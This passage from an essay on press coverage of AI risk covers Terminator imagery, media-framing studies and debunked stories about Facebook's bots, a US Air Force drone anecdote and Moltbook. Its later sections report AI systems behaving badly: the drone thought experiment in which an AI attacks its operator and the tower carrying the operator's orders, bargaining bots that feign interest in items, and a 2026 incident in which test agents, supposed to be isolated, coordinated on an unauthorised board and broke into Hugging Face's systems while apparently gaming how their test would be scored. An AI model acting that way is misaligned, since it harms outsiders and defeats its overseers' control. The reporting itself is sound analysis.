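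This suggests that money explains much of the difference, and opinion within the asteroid field also tended to follow funding. Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, saw the hazard as a rival to the basic research he favoured, and other planetary astronomers resented searches that drew on their small pool of grants. People who built survey telescopes were far keener, as were weapons laboratories short of work after the Cold War. Morrison (2000) noted in *NEO News (8/30/00) NEA Survey Status* that teams proposing space missions for other purposes had begun to mention asteroid searches as a justification. In nanotechnology, hardly anyone with a grant had anything to gain from warnings about grey goo, and many feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Money can't explain everything, because *Scientific American* ran a scathing article about Drexler in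 1996, years before the large budgets arrived.

Knowing who stood to gain also does not settle who was right. Smalley had an interest in protecting his field, but he was probably correct that runaway nanomachines were nothing to fear. The astronomers wanted telescopes, but their estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth have needed little revision.

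## The Terminator picture: AI warnings in the press from 2014

People who warned about AI in 2014 had no damage to show, whereas astronomers who warned about asteroids could eventually point to craters on Earth and black spots on Jupiter. Editors often illustrated the AI warnings with images from films. A favourite was the killer cyborg from *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity.

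### The warnings of 2014

Scientists themselves started linking AI warnings to films. According to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, the Huffington Post published a short article by four of them on 19 April 2014, the day after the film *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas, and the Independent reprinted it on 1 May. The four were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The reprint, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, begins with the film and its stars, Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

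The argument that followed had little to do with the film. The four wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and that a machine that outdid people could keep improving its own design. It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons nobody understood. They argued that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem. One of the institutes they listed was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had recently co-founded.

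A new film gave editors a reason to print the article that month, but it also encouraged readers to think of the danger as a film plot. *Stephen Hawking* (2014), insideHPC's summary of the article for people who work with supercomputers, had the word "Skynet" beside the first line. The website io9 ran the headline "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'". Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, objected that the word "could" deserved italics. The scientists had used "mistake" to mean dismissing the danger, but the headline applied it to building AI. It also named only Hawking, although Russell was the only author whose field was AI.

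Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The book sets out the usual argument for AI risk at length and applies it even to a machine with a goal as trivial as making paperclips. It is dense, and most people probably heard of it through Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

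The most widely quoted warning of 2014 came when the BBC asked Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also noted that others were less gloomy. The same day, 2 December, the blurb for a broadcast item, *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014), introduced his remark with a reference to "sci-fi films, like Terminator".

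The press treated milder statements similarly. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked for research on keeping AI safe and useful. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed and accused BBC News of printing a falsehood about it. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2014), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger full time, compared the study of AI risk with climate science in 1975, when a few researchers had an initial case but no consensus. He allowed that the problem might turn out to be easier than pessimists feared. His article ran with a picture of a humanoid robot's hand at a switchboard, and Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* ran with one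 of a robot arm.

These pictures misrepresent the argument. The machine Bostrom describes is software that needs no body and has no hatred of anyone. The Future of Life Institute complained in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that articles about Hawking's warnings typically showed an evil-looking armed robot and suggested that robots would rise up because they had become conscious or evil. It added that many AI researchers rolled their eyes at such headlines. Researchers who met the warning only in that form had good reason to, because the headlines presented a bad argument.

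But the people who gave the warnings had also used stories. The four scientists referred to the film *Transcendence*, Musk spoke of a demon, and Bostrom opened his book with a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl without first working out how to tame it. The Future of Life Institute had the actor Morgan Freeman on its advisory board, along with Hawking and Musk. Scientific American reported that alarm of the kind Tegmark was raising had prompted Musk to give the institute $10 million. Some of these men were persuading one another, so a reader who took each famous name as a separate judgment would have overestimated how many independent judgments there were.

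### Tweets and headlines

Neri and Cozman found that talk of existential risk rose on Twitter, and they attributed the rise to experts' statements. It followed the quarter of Musk's "demon" remark and Hawking's interview, which supports their explanation but doesn't show what people were reacting to. They left it to later researchers to trace how the message passed from user to user, so the rise could reflect Hawking's authority, exaggerated headlines or the appeal of Skynet jokes. The word "expert" is also used broadly here, since Hawking's expertise was in black holes and Musk's was in running companies. The public seems to have accepted their eminence as a substitute for a record in AI research.

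Most people who discussed AI on Twitter were not discussing existential risk either. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) collected 300 tweets over three weeks in April and May 2019 and found that 172 were about artificial intelligence (some of the others were about the basketball player Allen Iverson). Eight mentioned existential risk, seven oppression or discrimination, and six economic inequality. These numbers are too small to show which worry was the most common. They do suggest that worries rarely illustrated with a cyborg, such as discrimination and inequality, came up about as often as existential risk, which made up about a twentieth of the conversation by 2019.

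Newspaper coverage of AI was also more optimistic than its illustrations suggested. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of the *New York Times* which found that optimistic coverage had consistently outweighed pessimistic coverage.

The balance changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the release with the six months after. They chose 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, among them the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, because most earlier researchers had relied on paid newspapers, which many people don't read. The sample contained 5,846 articles and 49,120 sentences mentioning AI. A program labelled each sentence with the kinds of situation it described,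 such as a warning, a statement or something at risk. Two people then read 400 sentences that the program had linked to danger, 200 from each period, and separately judged whether AI was the source of the danger.

| Measure in Ryazanov and colleagues | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with some language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (first reader) | 35% | 64% |
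| Danger sentences with AI as the source (second reader) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat (first reader) | 13% | 28% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat (second reader) | 16% | 30.5% |

Alarming coverage of AI grew mostly because AI coverage as a whole grew. The share of articles with language of danger rose by less than a fifth, but the number of such articles went from about 50 a month to about 377. (The abstract gives the rise in total coverage as tenfold, but the monthly figures put it at a little over sixfold.) Sentences about warnings became three times as common relative to the rest.

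Much of the new worry was about particular abuses of AI, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, rather than about losing control of it. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to these abuses, and only secondarily to vague talk of "AI risks" that named no victim and no mechanism. Readers can't test a danger that nobody has described, so they fill it in from memory, which for many people means from films.

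### Arguing with a film

Amnon Eden, who ran the Sapience Project, a London think tank on the consequences of intelligent computing, had spent years trying to get believers and sceptics of the technological singularity to answer one another in print. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reported that nearly all careful writers on the subject rejected the idea of a robot uprising. They feared an indifferent machine, not a hostile one. Some critics nevertheless kept attacking the plots of films, and a few attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly disowned them. Eden partly blamed the popular press, including its habit of illustrating articles with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face.

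He thought the confusion did more than annoy people. Scientists quarrel in public all the time, but here one side was denying that there was anything to discuss. An American think tank had called Musk and Hawking fear-mongering luddites, and others spoke of the "Rapture of the Nerds". This was boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, and the films made it easy, since anyone can show that *The Matrix* is silly. (In that film machines farm people for electricity, and Eden notes that a human body generates about as much as a potato.)

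Eden gives a few examples, including articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica, but no count, so his report can't show how common the mistake was. He was also a participant who thought the concerns deserved a hearing. Still, the mistake is real, because proving that a computer wouldn't come to hate humanity refutes the Skynet scenario but not Bostrom's paperclip machine, whose danger doesn't depend on hatred.

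Films consistently misrepresent the danger of AI because they need a villain and something to film. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study the subject at Cambridge, examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and grouped their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that machines will give them longer lives, freedom from work, the satisfaction of their desires, and power over enemies. They fear losing their humanity, becoming useless, losing interest in one another, and having the machines turn on them. Kelley and colleagues cite a complaint by Cave and his co-authors that English-language stories about AI tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. When Cave's team presented the eight themes to the British public, a strong majority of the themes aroused more concern than excitement. An uprising is only one of the eight, but it is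 by far the easiest to film, because a program that skilfully pursues a slightly wrong goal gives a director no villain and little to show.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was complaining about this before any of the famous warnings. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. People who ask this seldom believe the films are true, but they reason from them as if the events had happened. Films are poor evidence because a screenwriter decides who wins, whereas nobody arranged the outcomes of the real wars that historians learn from. A film also can't express uncertainty the way a forecaster can by giving three outcomes a third each, because it has to show one of them.

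His objection applies to believers as much as to sceptics. A vivid story can make a claim seem likelier than it is, because each added detail makes the events easier to picture but less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. Every step sounds plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). The story's persuasiveness is therefore not a reliable measure of the odds. This doesn't make the general danger improbable, as there may be many other routes to the same end.

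Sceptics make the reverse error when they treat resemblance to a film as a refutation. Resemblance counts against a warning only if false warnings look like films more often than true ones do. Perhaps they do, but the resemblance may still be only weak evidence. If 30 per cent of false warnings about technology and 20 per cent of true ones resembled a film, someone who gave a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 7 per cent on noticing the resemblance. Fiction writers have imagined so many futures that some were bound to match later events. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

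One better reason to discount a warning that sounds like a film is that the speaker may have got the idea from the film. Stories of rebellious machines are older than computers, so they could have influenced everyone who wrote about the danger. But I. J. Good published his argument nearly two decades before *The Terminator*, and Stanley Kubrick then consulted him on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In any case, the borrowing matters only if the idea has no other support, and Russell's reasons for worry can be checked without knowing whether films influenced him.

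### What films do to an audience

The campaigners thought Terminator pictures made people laugh at a serious danger, while many roboticists complained that they made people too afraid of robots. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that she and her colleagues spent dinner parties explaining that they were not evil, because the public heard a mostly one-sided discussion. *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), which quotes her, blames an "epidemic" of screenplays hostile to robots. Both effects depend on people having seen the films, and most had. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a list of AI films, and another survey in which 58 per cent got information about AI from films, television and social media.

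Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether a science-fiction label changes public opinion of weapons that choose their own targets. Activists who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban had accused the activists of using the phrase to scare people. As she reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans for their opinions, using military language such as "autonomous weapons" with half of them and "lethal robots" or "killer robots" with the other half. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference. When a reader suggested that a comic-book label might make the issue look trivial, Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too, and had found little effect either way. Groups of 500 are too small, however,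 to rule out a shift of a few percentage points. The activists she had spoken to had chosen the label mainly to attract the press, and it seemed to be working.

She and her colleague Kevin Young published a further experiment in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They gave another 1,000 Americans a list of science fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that killer robots were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the label changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

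That last result is tentative because it concerns a small group, and people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in ways that films didn't cause. Respondents who explained their opposition gave moral or tactical reasons and rarely mentioned fiction. Young and Carpenter inferred that people feared the weapons themselves. But autonomous weapons are much closer to existing technology than superintelligence is, so people might rely more on films when they think about superintelligence.

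Disaster films offer a different sort of evidence, because many people see one at once and researchers can question them before and after. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. Pollsters mostly found that views on nuclear policy had changed little, though both supporters and opponents of President Reagan's arms policy had expected the film to transform opinion. But Reagan himself, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

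*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is closer to the case of AI, since it exaggerates a danger that scientists take seriously. In the film, climate change brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about global warming, and more inclined to do something about it, than those who hadn't. But only about a tenth of adults had seen it, too few to change national opinion much, and people who already cared may have been more likely to go. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned cinema-goers before and after the film. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but came to think extreme events caused by it were less likely. If that holds for AI, the campaigners and the roboticists could both be right, since a film may leave people more anxious about a danger but less convinced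 that it will happen.

Fiction can also change more than people's beliefs. In the three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), stories about dystopian societies made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not lower people's trust in politics, although most commentators had expected them to.

Fiction has influenced policy most clearly when it led someone to ask a question. In *WarGames* (1983) a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning about this weakness since 1967. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told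 him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. He did not have to decide how far to trust a film, because his staff could examine the computers, whereas in 2014 there was no superintelligence to examine.

The most recent of these experiments deals with AI directly. Critics often say that writers inflate AI by describing it as if it were a person who "thinks" or "decides", and a newspaper that illustrates software with a humanoid robot does something similar in pictures. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study run from New York University, tested such language on 815 Americans. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages taken from published articles, and answered again. The neutral articles came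 in two versions. One described how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, while the other described "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for chatbots and recommendation systems, 12 of 13 measures favoured the conclusion that it had no effect, and the thirteenth was unclear.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, including a passage that compared AI with nuclear weapons. In less than an hour, their opinion of AI's effect on society fell. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had an effect than if it had none. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, and the same ratio for that change was about 37. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles persuaded them that humans might lose control of AI, which was the danger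 the articles warned about.

The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. The result about society is stronger because they asked the same question both times. They compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, not with a group that had read something else. They also dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, whereas most people who saw Hawking's warning in 2014 read a headline at most.

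Attentive readers, then, were influenced far more by what an article claimed than by whether it used verbs suited to a human being. This is some evidence against the idea that style alone makes people believe or dismiss a warning. But neither Hou and colleagues nor Young and Carpenter tested whether a picture of the Terminator beside a warning about AI changes how likely people think the warning is to be true. The campaigners' complaint about the pictures therefore rests mainly on Eden's examples and on the evidence from British cinema-goers, who had watched a film about the weather, not AI.

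## False and stretched stories: Facebook's chatbots, the air force drone and Moltbook

A picture of the Terminator distorts a scientist's real warning. Reporters and social media users have also spread false or exaggerated stories about AI systems rebelling. Three of these stories reached very large audiences, in 2017, 2023 and 2026.

### The chatbots that drifted from English

In June 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on chatbots trained to bargain over a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth ten points in total to each bot, but neither bot knew the other's values, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people hired online. They then practised against another bot, which made them more likely to reuse wording that had led to a good deal.

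The bots did not need good English to make good deals, and when the researchers let both learn at once, the wording drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers fixed this by letting only one bot learn and adding more practice on human dialogues. The paper covers this in a sentence or two. Facebook described it a little more colourfully in its announcement of 14 June, writing that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating".

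BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On 14 July a design site run by the magazine Fast Company published an article on the bots. It reported that the researchers had noticed the new language and "then they stopped it", a line that Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated. The next day Elon Musk told American state governors that AI threatened civilisation, and he and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg soon quarrelled about it in public. On 29 July the site Inquisitr combined the bots' gibberish with Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, an Indian news agency cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from the agency. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* gave the reason as "things got out of hand". Gizmodo collected headlines about the story, including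 "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI".

The reported shutdown made the story spread, because it turned a training fault into a plot in which people notice the danger just in time. This detail was also nearly true. Mike Lewis, who led the research paper, told Snopes that his team had stopped those experiments, but without panic and without ending the project. If that counts as shutting down AI, he said, every researcher does it whenever they stop a job on a machine. The chatbots' language did not surprise specialists either. An OpenAI intern described such drift as "a very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

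Corrections came quickly. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and the BBC published a debunking within two days. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) contrasted the BBC's response with the British tabloids. But The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) shows that a correction may change little. The newspaper rewrote the text to say that nobody had panicked and added a note at the end, but years later the shutdown claim was still in the headline, so anyone who read only the headline would get the old story.

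The excitement also drew attention away from a more interesting result. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something valuable. Lewis and colleagues called this deceit, and nobody had programmed the bots to do it. A machine that finds a dishonest tactic that serves its goal is much closer to the usual argument for AI risk than a machine that talks gibberish, though a bluff about hats is harmless. None of the headlines that BOOM and Gizmodo collected was about the bluffing.

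Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that corporate laboratories shared the blame because they promoted their results aggressively. Facebook's announcement supports his view, since the company wrote in it that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say".

### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported on the event, and on 1 June the programmer Simon Willison copied the crucial passage to his blog (Willison, 2023). The passage describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. Because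 training had taught the drone to prefer destroying missiles, it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. In the rest of the anecdote, the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten sites worth one point each and the operator forbids strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys scores six, while one that first kills the operator scores ten. If killing the operator loses the drone five points, it scores only five that way, so obeying is better. But destroying the communication tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that instead still scores ten.

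The anecdote became news because of the word "test" and the rank of the man describing it. The society had also supplied the film reference by heading the section "AI – is Skynet here already?" (Reuters, *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*, 2023). Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported the story as a real test. A screenshot of a Vice headline circulated on Instagram on 2 June (Dillard, *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, 2023).

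An Air Force spokesperson denied the story the same day, calling it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Air Force Times, 2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken, but also that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome", according to Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, which rated the original claim false. Some outlets that had carried the story corrected it, as Jalopnik did in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, but others did not. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found more than two weeks later that many Balkan media had never passed on the clarification, and Reuters found people still sharing the original story. The correction also relies on the military's word, since Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone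 ‘attacked’ operators* could not independently verify which simulations the Air Force had run.

The correction established that there had been no test, but it didn't refute the reasoning in the story. A real test would have shown that a training method in use produces a drone that turns on its operator. The thought experiment shows only that a careless scoring rule would reward a drone for doing so, and the drone would still have to discover that behavior. Even in a simulator, someone would first have to program an operator whom the drone could shoot. Readers frightened by the "test" should have become less worried after the correction, but those who already accepted the reasoning had little reason to change their minds.

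### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, could post. People could only watch. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and propose a private language. Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" and shared a post calling for places where humans could not watch the bots talk.

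MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared, as Business Today (2026) reported. The post suited headlines because it seemed to show a machine that wanted to hide from people. The magazine called even the posts that bots did write "more puppetry than autonomy", a line that the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *On Moltbook* (2026). People had set up each bot and told it how to behave. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several famous screenshots to people marketing products, or to posts that had never been on the site. His testimony is more credible because his employer exists largely to warn about AI, which gave him a reason to leave the screenshots unchallenged.

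In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the agents' activity people had steered. The software behind the agents wakes them on a fixed cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at steady intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours give about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

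The data do not fully support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". An irregular posting schedule can result from a server crash, and it does not show who wrote the posts. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto had a schedule that was neither clearly regular nor clearly irregular. Li attributed the anti-human theme to people mainly because its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again, but the joke may simply have lost its appeal. Li also says the restart confirms the method, but writes in one place that human-steered agents returned first and in another that the automatic ones did.

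Even a manifesto written without human help would have been weak evidence of AI systems' goals. Max Read, a journalist quoted in Reason (2026), compared Moltbook to a science fiction story that many authors were writing together. Chatbots learn from human writing, which contains many stories about robot uprisings, so some will write one when placed in a forum for robots. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with access to its owner's passwords could do damage while acting out such a story.

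This time the correction reached people, but unevenly. On 3 February Fortune (2026) reported that the extinction plots appeared to be largely fake, and that the real trouble was malware and an exposed database of passwords and email addresses. Three days later Fortune's website carried an Associated Press article, Huamani's *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026), under a headline that described the agents as plotting "to overthrow humans". Huamani acknowledged in the second sentence that some people appeared to be posing as bots.

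Some debunkers exaggerated too. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter by critics of the industry, declared that everything about Moltbook was hype. Daily Dot quoted sceptics celebrating that it was all fake, although it also pointed out that nobody could say how much of the site's content humans had written. Li thinks that calling it pure fabrication ignores the tens of thousands of agents that really were reading and answering one another. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) more modestly treats the posts as evidence of patterns on the site, not of how independent agents behave, which seems right.

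### Why such stories spread

A journalist quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* gives the commercial explanation that shallow or sensational technology stories take less work and often attract more readers. Researchers have tested whether such stories do attract more readers.

Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the records of Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story, so any consistent difference in clicks had to come from the presentation. The data covered about 105,000 versions, which readers saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, equivalent to a rise from about 1.54 clicks per hundred views to 1.58. The effect is small,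 though an editor who chooses headlines every day will notice it. Words expressing sadness raised the click rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it. The study therefore supports the general claim that bad news attracts more clicks, but not the particular claim that frightening news does, and it covers only one site's audience in the mid-2010s.

For *The spread of true and false news online*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) collected every story on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 that any of six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. They followed about 126,000 chains of retweets involving some three million people. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both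 kinds about equally, so people were responsible for the difference. The false stories were also more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that are already attracting attention, so the result may not apply to ordinary news. However, a second sample that the fact-checkers had not chosen gave similar results.

Neither study was about AI, but novelty could help explain why all three stories spread. It also puts corrections at a disadvantage, because readers usually learn from them that nothing much happened.

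If people share stretched stories more often than sound ones, most of what readers see can be stretched even when most reporting is sound. Suppose that a tenth of published stories are stretched, that people share each of them twenty times as often as a sound one, and that exposure is proportional to sharing. For every 100 stories published, the ten stretched ones produce 200 units of exposure and the ninety sound ones produce 90, so stretched stories make up 200/290, or about 69 per cent, of what readers see.

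The figure of twenty is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If people shared stretched stories only 1.7 times as often, roughly the advantage Vosoughi and his colleagues found, the share would be about 16 per cent. But if that advantage applied again each time a story passed from one group of readers to the next, it would compound to about 14 times after five rounds and 24 times after six. So a reader who complains that all AI news is nonsense may be describing their own feed quite accurately but be wrong about what reporters publish.

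### Crying wolf

Many researchers fear these stories will do lasting harm. In *The unhinged discourse around AI*, Naughton quotes Lipton, who calls the problem an "AI misinformation epidemic". One common worry is that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a true one, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf".

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. Simmons and Sutter concluded that people in those areas had stopped responding to warnings, although they had data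 only on casualties, not on how people responded.

Later researchers asked people directly and got conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, but also that people had little idea how common false alarms were where they lived. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take it. People may misreport what they do in a storm, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. A cry-wolf effect probably exists in some places, but it is not universal.

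It is even less certain that the effect carries over to AI. One agency issues tornado warnings, and people know within the hour whether it was right. Newspapers and anonymous accounts spread most of the false stories about AI, while scientists and campaigners gave most of the warnings, so the stories damage the credibility of the warnings only if the public fails to separate the two groups. Musk makes them harder to separate, because he has warned about AI and also promoted Moltbook.

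Research on clickbait is about trust in the outlet rather than belief in the danger. In experiments by Logan Molyneux and Mark Coddington (2020), clickbait headlines slightly lowered readers' opinion of an article's credibility and quality. False stories could also have the opposite effect to the one Lipton's colleagues fear. If people remember a claim but forget its source, as Hovland and Weiss's students did, some will stay afraid of a killer drone long after they have forgotten the denial.

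No published study appears to have measured a cry-wolf effect for AI. A simple experiment would be to show some people a false story and its correction, show others neither, and then compare how seriously the two groups take a well-supported warning. Hou and colleagues found that people became more pessimistic after reading about catastrophe, but did not test what happens when a story is debunked.

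### The break-in at Hugging Face

A story of this kind was true in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. The news therefore began with the victim's report of a break-in rather than a screenshot or an anecdote.

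There is little evidence on how many people believed the story at first. Anyone who remembered Moltbook had good reason to ask whether people had been steering the agents, and whether a company that sells AI was exaggerating what its product could do. There was less reason than usual to suspect exaggeration, because a company is unlikely to promote its product by admitting that the product attacked another company.

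On 26 August OpenAI published its account, and so did two outside organisations: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, whereas on Moltbook outsiders had guessed who was in charge from the timing of posts.

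The outside investigation showed that the event was larger than a reader might have supposed, but less like a film. METR found no sign that hatred of people was the main motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test would be scored, which is closer to Hamilton's imaginary drone than to Skynet. The incident shows that agents can coordinate in ways their developers have forbidden and harm outsiders in the process, which nobody had established on Moltbook. It does not show that AI could escape human control for good, since OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they had done. Agence France-Presse reported that nearly 700 AI agents had coordinated the attack. Its headline resembled those of 2017, but it matched the findings.

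## The open letters of 2023: famous signatories and the charge of distraction

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had tens of thousands of messages and files to examine. People who warned about AI in the spring of 2023 had no comparable evidence, because ChatGPT was a few months old and had not carried out such an attack. They collected signatures instead, hoping that readers who couldn't judge the argument would trust the people who endorsed it.

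### A long letter with a demand

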